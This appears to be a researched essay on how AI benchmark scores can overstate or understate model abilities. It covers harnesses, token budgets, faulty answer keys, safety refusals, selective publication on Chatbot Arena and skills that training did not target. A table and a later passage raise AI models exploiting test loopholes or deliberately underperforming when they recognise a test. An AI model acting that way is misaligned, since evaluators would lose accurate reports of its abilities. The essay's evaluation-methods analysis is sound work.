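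The gap between example and hidden scores averaged 10.6 points on tasks whose examples resembled the hidden cases, and 23.8 points on tasks whose examples deliberately differed from them. Two tasks, which required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions, had gaps of 67 to 70 points. Without them, the overall average falls from 18 points to 12. The models still ranked almost the same on the examples as on the hidden cases (a rank correlation of 0.96), much as the rebuilt ImageNet test lowered scores but kept the ranking.

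### From half the time to four times in five

METR's time horizons usually give the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, a rate few employers would accept. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model METR tested in 2026, the horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% and about 3 hours at 80%, less than a fifth as long. The 16-hour figure is a minimum because METR's tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

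Longer jobs give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a job has ten steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing the job is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

To finish nine jobs out of ten, the model would have to get each step right about 99% of the time. The calculation assumes it never notices a mistake. If it caught and repaired half of its mistakes, each step would succeed 95% of the time and the whole job 60% of the time.

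Accumulating mistakes don't fully explain METR's figures. If Mythos Preview made fatal mistakes at a constant rate and finished half of its 16-hour tasks, it should finish 80% of tasks lasting about 5 hours, but METR's figure is 3 hours. It probably fails some of the shorter tasks because they are hard for it in ways that their length doesn't capture.

In other kinds of work, task length may not matter much. Models did worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they finish some coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. The three newest models completed only 73 projects between them, so the Center could have missed a moderate effect of length. Still, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-day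 jobs.

How much a given success rate is worth depends on the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the speed-up when an expert lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

An expert working alone needed an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast, but it succeeded on 39% of tasks. Adding 109 minutes for review and the time to redo the failed tasks brings the average to 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. With these review times, a model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before it saves any time. GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5%, so it would have made the expert slower.

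The time saving is a calculation, and no one timed experts working this way. METR's first trial with programmers showed that the time saved in practice can be very different from what people expect. The formula also leaves out the damage from mistakes that the expert misses. Other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

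### When a low score understates a model

All-or-nothing grading can make useful work look worthless. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test that scatters the necessary information across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 85% of the time, it meets all 20 only about 4% of the time, even though the average report lacks only three. Such a report is still a good result if a colleague can quickly add the missing parts, though it is a poor one if nobody checks it.

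SemiAnalysis reports that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and that Astra comes first when those fields are left out. It attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. Customers who can't switch the filters off would get the same refusals, so the lower scores are a fair measure of the products but not of the models' abilities.

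Disagreement among graders can move a score in either direction. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Suppose one piece of work is always truly better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would therefore score only 82%, and one whose work was always worse would still score 18%. Real graders probably agree more when the difference is obvious, as GPT-4o's 12.5% suggests. But the 74% that GPT-5.2 Pro reached may be closer to the highest possible score than it looks.

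Mazeika and colleagues report much higher agreement, above 94%, for the Remote Labor Index. But two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence that judges agree on which projects deserve to pass. AI judges are not yet a good substitute for human judges. The Center for AI Safety built one that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

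Low scores can also come from how evaluators choose tasks. The OWE-Bench team rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged at least two-thirds of the way to the best achievable score, and kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed automated checks.

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 (8.3%). Part of the overall rise came from a better harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work.

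### Signs from the freelance market

None of these tests has been compared with the results businesses get from the same models on the same jobs. Freelance job listings allow a rough comparison. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* reports that Freelancer.com listings for correcting AI-generated work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Graphic design was the most common category. Freelancers complained that clients expected quick, cheap repairs to work that could take as long to fix as to do from scratch. The increase fits the low automation rates, but listings would also rise if more people used AI and the failure rate stayed the same.

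The same article cites a study in *Management Science* that found that posts for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation fell 21%, relative to less exposed jobs, within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived. Those early systems were much weaker than the agents that completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index in 2025. Clients may have accepted lower quality, or used AI for part of a job and done the rest themselves, and the index counts neither as automation. A low automation rate is therefore good evidence that a model can't replace a freelancer on a whole project, but freelancers may still lose work to it.

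## Can a test score hide abilities that a model has?

Part of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index came from giving agents more time and better software, so the first scores probably understated what 2025 models could do. A score depends on both the model and the elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's best performance), so a capable model can score poorly if the elicitation is careless.

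The parts of a test that can inflate a score can usually deflate one too.

| Part of the test | How it can raise a score | How it can lower a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Testers tune the wording on the test questions | The prompt leaves no room for working |
| Harness | Its files contain the solution | It throws away the model's earlier reasoning |
| Computing budget | The model can try until it is right | The run stops before the model has finished |
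| Answer key | A guess matches the key by luck | The key rejects a correct answer |
| Safety filters | Testers remove filters that customers face | Refusals count as wrong answers |
| Awareness of the test | The model exploits a loophole | The model does badly on purpose |

Trials with people can also underestimate how much AI helps. METR's second productivity experiment probably did, because some of the keenest AI users chose not to take part.

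### Prompts, tools and extra training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a finished model without repeating its costly initial training. To compare techniques that help with different tasks, they used a "compute-equivalent gain":

gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the technique. If a small model with a better prompt matches a plain model trained with five times as much computation, the prompt has a gain of 5.

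One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers show a model a few worked solutions so that it reasons step by step before answering. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths, this helped a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than enlarging it about ninefold, to 540 billion parameters. On a puzzle about joining letters, it helped more than a 67-fold enlargement. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a few examples could hardly teach it arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the ability that the ordinary test missed.

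Tools are a less clear case. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other programs. It then beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The calculator does the arithmetic, however, so the higher score reflects both the model and its tools. Toolformer also had a translation program, yet it showed no significant improvement in translation.

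Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and those that required extra training typically added less than 1% to the original training computation. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. They took the numbers from papers by other researchers, who may have picked benchmarks that favored their own techniques. The largest PaLM model was also undertrained for its size, which exaggerates the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains with newer models.

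Prompt wording now matters less on simple question sets, partly because reasoning models work through problems without being told to. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance because the benchmark has only 198 questions.

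### Harnesses and faulty connections

The harness has a much larger effect when a model has to work through many steps. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. By comparison, the best reported score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit.

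The company that runs a model for outside users can also lower its score. When Epoch tested GLM-4.6, another open model, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was around 80% when some companies ran it and below 40% when others did, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests because there were too many. Epoch doesn't normally count these failures as wrong answers, but did so here to show their effect. It found more such problems with GLM-4.6 than with older models. Independent scores from the days after a release, when interest is highest, may therefore be too low.

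Testers may also be unable to run every task. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested o3, because of problems with its infrastructure. If it had counted the other 23 as failures, a model that solved all 477 would have scored only 95.4%.

Harness faults can also raise a model's score. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained each project's later history, where the model could read the solutions.

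Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, but using the best available products, such as Claude Code, to find out what AI can do. Customising the harness for each model makes comparisons harder, and testers may end up tuning it to the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses the same plain command-line harness for every model.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

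In 2026, the choice of harness was publicly disputed for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal. People can solve all the games, but the score also depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the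 record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long record with a summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups on its "semi-private" games, which are separate from the public ones. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

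| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. Astra therefore seems to have scored low with the Standard harness mainly because it lost track of what it had learned. The best run with the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

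Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, and acknowledges that the site's earlier coverage got this wrong. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

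The 62.7% score is better for ranking Astra against other models, although even a uniform harness favours models that perform well without their earlier reasoning. The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether Astra can solve these games, because the Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves the model's own earlier work and adds no hints about the rules. ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score shows human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

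### How long the model may keep trying

A time limit can hide an ability, just as a bad harness can. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from larger budgets of tokens, the pieces of text they read and write. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, and added earlier data from two cybersecurity tests.

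Each model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the largest budget that published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
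| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. For software tasks, the usual budgets already seem large enough to get nearly all of the gain.

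AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because it starts from a much lower budget. How much ability a test hides therefore depends on the budget at which its testers would have stopped.

Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model could have finished them with more tokens. No model completed a simulated cyberattack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

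The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI estimates that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, have an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, it estimates the same chance for tasks that take 14 hours. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

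Some of the gain from more attempts is luck or outside help. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance with each answer and submits 12. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether it was right, but by only 9.3 points when it wasn't. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give the model that feedback. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had it. High-budget scores are therefore more relevant to work such as programming, where an agent can test its own output, than to giving medical advice.

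Using more tokens doesn't always raise a model's score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on BOTS v1, a test of defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

### Wrong answer keys and refusals

Even unlimited tokens can't earn a mark from a key that rejects the right answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, while guessing can keep them above zero. Both effects fit into one formula, which extends the earlier one for guessing:

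S = k(1 − b) + (1 − k)/n

S is the score, k is the share of questions whose answers the model knows, b is the share with a wrong key, and n is the number of options. Suppose 10% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong. A model that knows everything scores 90%, and one that knows 80% of the answers scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77

Guessing added 5 points to the score, and errors in the answer key removed 8. On this test, scores are too high for models that know less than about 71% of the answers and too low for models that know more.

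Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, so errors in a benchmark mostly lower scores. Epoch AI corrected or deleted 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on Tier 4, and a model that could solve half of the problems would have scored about 31% instead of 50%. The highest possible score was probably above 62%, because some corrections may have fixed smaller faults. Still, errors can take many points even from a model that is far below the maximum. Overly strict tests on SWE-bench Verified also lowered models' scores.

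A refusal can also turn a question the model could answer into a lost mark. If a model refuses 30% of the questions on a biology test and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Leaving out the refused questions gives 60%, but this may also be misleading, because the model may refuse the hardest questions most often. The lower score is the right one for a customer who can't switch off the safety filters, as it was on GDPx. Judging what a criminal could do by getting around the filters requires a test without them, as in Active Site's laboratory trial.

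A model might also lose marks deliberately, especially if it can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to tell the difference.

### What a failure can prove

In most of these cases, somebody changed the test and the model then succeeded. A success under fair conditions shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that it failed under those conditions. Even repeated failures leave a lot of room for doubt. If a model fails a task n times in a row, the highest success rate that still fits the results reasonably well is about

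p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task in each condition. If a model fails all five, the upper limit on its success rate is 45%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If it fails 100 out of 100, the limit is 3%. Both limits apply only to the prompt, harness and budget that the testers used.

Blaming every failure on poor elicitation would also be a mistake, because no number of failed prompts can disprove the claim that a better one would have worked. The claim becomes useful when someone identifies a specific obstacle that testers can remove. For example, OpenAI blamed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score and tripled the score by changing them.

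The same approach can show that an explanation for a low score is wrong. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model, labelled Model E, reached the token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A much larger token budget brought almost no improvement. This doesn't prove that Model E could never solve those tasks, but the token limit is no longer a good explanation for its failures. Ruling out each such explanation makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability.

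How much a hidden ability matters depends on who might bring it out. A company that buys a model gets little from an ability that appears only after weeks of expert work, but a dangerous ability may matter even if only one determined person brings it out. Davidson and colleagues point out that most developers can't afford to train a leading model, but many people can afford to improve a finished one.

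### Ways to set an upper limit

Evaluators can check whether a score has stopped rising before they treat it as a model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, g is 3/0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget. Growth below 1 point counts as weak. By this standard, all six models tested on TerminalBench and all ten tested on the short cybersecurity tasks were still improving at the largest budget. AISI is using similar checks to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a low score is poor evidence of a model's ability.

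When a model's score levels off, it has reached a limit only for the method used in that test. On HealthBench, all six models stopped gaining from extra tokens within the usual budget, but letting them submit several answers and counting the best still raised their success rate by about 14 points.

Testers can also train a model on examples of the task before testing it. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. Success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. Davidson and colleagues describe one case in which models wrote their own programming puzzles and trained on the solutions that worked. This training used about 0.04% of the original training computation and helped the smallest model more than making it 22 times larger did. Because the models trained so little, and on their own output, the training may have mostly brought out abilities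 they already had. In another case, Google used about 10% of the original computation to train PaLM on scientific and mathematical papers. The version with 8 billion parameters then beat the 540-billion version without this training on hard maths problems, and much of that improvement probably came from learning new material. The distinction matters less for safety, since someone with access to the model could do the same training.

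Because nobody can try every technique, Davidson and colleagues suggest treating the measured level of a dangerous ability as a minimum and adding safeguards before it reaches the level that would cause concern. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached a danger threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. A rule like this requires many attempts per task, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail five times in a row 59% of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

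The right size for such a safety margin is still a guess. Davidson and colleagues expect that combining several techniques would add less than the sum of their separate gains, but they had too little data to estimate how much less. A wide margin also restricts some models that are not dangerous.

Outside testers can catch what a developer's own staff miss or have little reason to look for. A developer benefits from getting the best performance out of its own model, but has less reason to do the same for a competitor's model or for a dangerous ability that would delay a release. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then 78%, and finally 83%. This doesn't show bad intent, since some of the other changes favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI attributes most such differences to how each test was run.

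Outsiders have also found abilities that a standard test missed. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed every level with a harness made by Nvidia. The more help with the games Nvidia built into the harness, the less of the improvement comes from the model's own abilities.

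## Does training toward benchmarks inflate the tested abilities and conceal the rest?

A harness built for one set of games can raise a model's score on those games without helping it do anything else. Training can have the same effect. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can choose training data that helps with those. One hypothesis about the results has two halves:

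- Effort aimed at tested skills raises scores more than it raises general ability, so people who rely on the scores overrate the model.
- Skills that nobody tests or trains for go unmeasured, so people underrate or overlook them.

Inflated scores and hidden abilities can occur separately. A model trained on leaked maths questions will score too high in maths, but it may have no unexpected skills. Another model may have accurate scores and also be good at identifying anonymous authors from their writing style, an ability nobody has tested.

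If one half of this claim is true, the other is less likely to be. If training on tested skills improves little else, it inflates scores but produces few unexpected skills. If it improves many other skills too, scores are a fair guide to general ability, and untested skills are more likely to appear.

### Goodhart's law

The usual argument that training toward benchmarks inflates the tested abilities is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a school is judged on a published list of spelling words, teachers will drill the list, and test scores will improve much more than the children's spelling.

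Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's real quality and ξ is systematic bias, which includes the effect of training toward the test's format or scoring rule. The random noise ε matters less when the benchmark's validity, B, is higher. A developer can raise the score s without raising q by training toward the test, which increases ξ, or by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, which takes advantage of ε.

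### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 1,200, and the test's standard error is 10 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its expected value is

1,200 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,215

The extra 15 points are pure luck. A slightly better rival with a true score of 1,210 would rank lower on average if it were tested only once.

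If the versions differ in ability, some of the gain is real. If true ability varies across versions with standard deviation τ, and noise in the scores has standard deviation σ, the real share of the gain is τ²/(τ² + σ²). When both are 10 points, the top scorer among ten versions is about 22 points above the average version, and about 11 of those points reflect greater ability.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

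Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that users will prefer the higher-scoring model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

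To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise. This was right, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because noise is what makes publishing only the higher score misleading.

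The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both be right. LMArena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores on which the simulated gain depends. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

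A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. Ignoring ties, a score based on v votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√v points. The table shows how far, on average, the highest-scoring of several equally good versions would exceed its true score.

| Versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each (points) | Gain with 3,000 votes each (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
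| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A 17-point lead means users prefer the model only about 52% of the time, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close. The gain also shrinks as new votes come in. If a company picks its best version after 2,000 votes and the released model receives 2,000 more, half of the lucky gain remains in the combined score. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

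LMArena also said that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. The blogger Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies did not address the main issue, that companies could publish only their best result. According to The Decoder, LMArena's operators think it is good if testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer.

That defence works only if people can use the model that earned the votes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, which puzzled users, who didn't find it that good. The likely explanation, given in the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the version on the site was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users.

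Companies also receive the prompts that people send to their models and could train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Old prompts are useful because people repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To measure the effect of such training, the team trained a small model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

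| Training data from the Arena (%) | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Score on MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The tested skill improved a lot while the MMLU score didn't rise, which is direct evidence that training toward a benchmark inflates the tested abilities. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real site. MMLU is also a limited check. A short round of extra training teaches a model few new facts, so its score had little room to rise, and the test may have missed improvements in other skills.

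### Scores that rise together

Models that score well in maths also tend to score well in coding, which we wouldn't expect if training improved only the skills it targeted. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Epoch AI warns that time explains some of this correlation, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

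The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes further and combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns α(C − D) into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

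They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the single capability number explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. It also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did. Its R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

However, scores that rise together don't refute the idea that training toward benchmarks inflates the tested abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who raises it improves all the scores. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. In the same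 way, a pupil's marks may rise in every subject because she has learned to study better, or because her parents hired a tutor for each subject.

The index can also inherit any inflation in the benchmarks it combines. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the index measures a tendency to score high on benchmarks, which may give a distorted picture of ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises the related problem that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty suits both. It therefore uses four skill scales instead of one.

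### Differences between developers

Epoch AI also looked at what remains after removing general capability. It used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard maths.

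The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but it fits the impression that Anthropic concentrates on coding and agents. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. They call this weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

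The differences have continued in newer models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude kept its lead in software engineering in May, though its weakness in maths might be shrinking. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

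A weakness in one model can disappear quickly in later ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version. Apart from the effect of the corrections, the rise could come from a deliberate focus on maths or from general improvement, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how Anthropic trained the models.

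Two models can also rank differently on tests within a single field. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several coding tests. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench (56% against 37%) but lower on DeepSWE (68% against 72%).

These results suggest that scores partly follow developers' priorities, which supports the contingent view. They don't show that the scores are inflated, since Claude may do better on coding tests because it is better at coding. Showing inflation requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests, or the drop in scores from visible to hidden cases in OWE-Bench. Contamination can also raise a score even if developers don't deliberately target the benchmark.

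### Skills that nobody aimed for

The best-known recent example of a skill that training did not target is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that performs well in most areas but is "strikingly capable" at computer security. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers call its ability to turn such flaws into working attacks a step-change over earlier models.

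According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. The difference matters because ordinary programming involves finding and fixing bugs, so a model could learn a lot about security without anyone intending it to.

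If Anthropic's account is right, a powerful skill can develop without being a target. But the AI Security Institute had measured models' cyber abilities since 2023, and it found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) reports that the model's scores also jumped on many other benchmarks. Existing tests didn't show the full extent of the skill, however, because Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench.

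This evidence is one developer's account of one model, and nobody outside the company can check the training data. Older examples are better documented. Models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, and CLIP did well on ImageNet without training on its labels. But in both cases researchers noticed the skill because a test for it already existed, so known examples can't show how many skills remain undiscovered. A skill can also stay hidden because testers elicit it poorly.

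Observers could try to predict untested abilities from tested ones. Ho and colleagues give a formula for the time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

It predicts about 108 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (C = 2.51) and 181 minutes for GPT-5 (C = 2.65), so a small error in C changes the prediction a lot. Predictions based on SWE-bench Verified or LiveBench alone were worse than guessing the average.

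This method works only if some models have already taken the test. For a skill that nobody has tested, the score formula has no difficulty D or slope α. A rising index is a reason to expect improvement in such a skill, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

### Training on everything at once

The main objection to the idea that training toward benchmarks inflates the tested abilities is that developers no longer aim at a few tests. According to Epoch AI, they are investing heavily in specialised data, including simulated work environments for particular industries, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Practising thousands of varied tasks might build general ability by teaching habits such as planning, checking work and recovering from mistakes.

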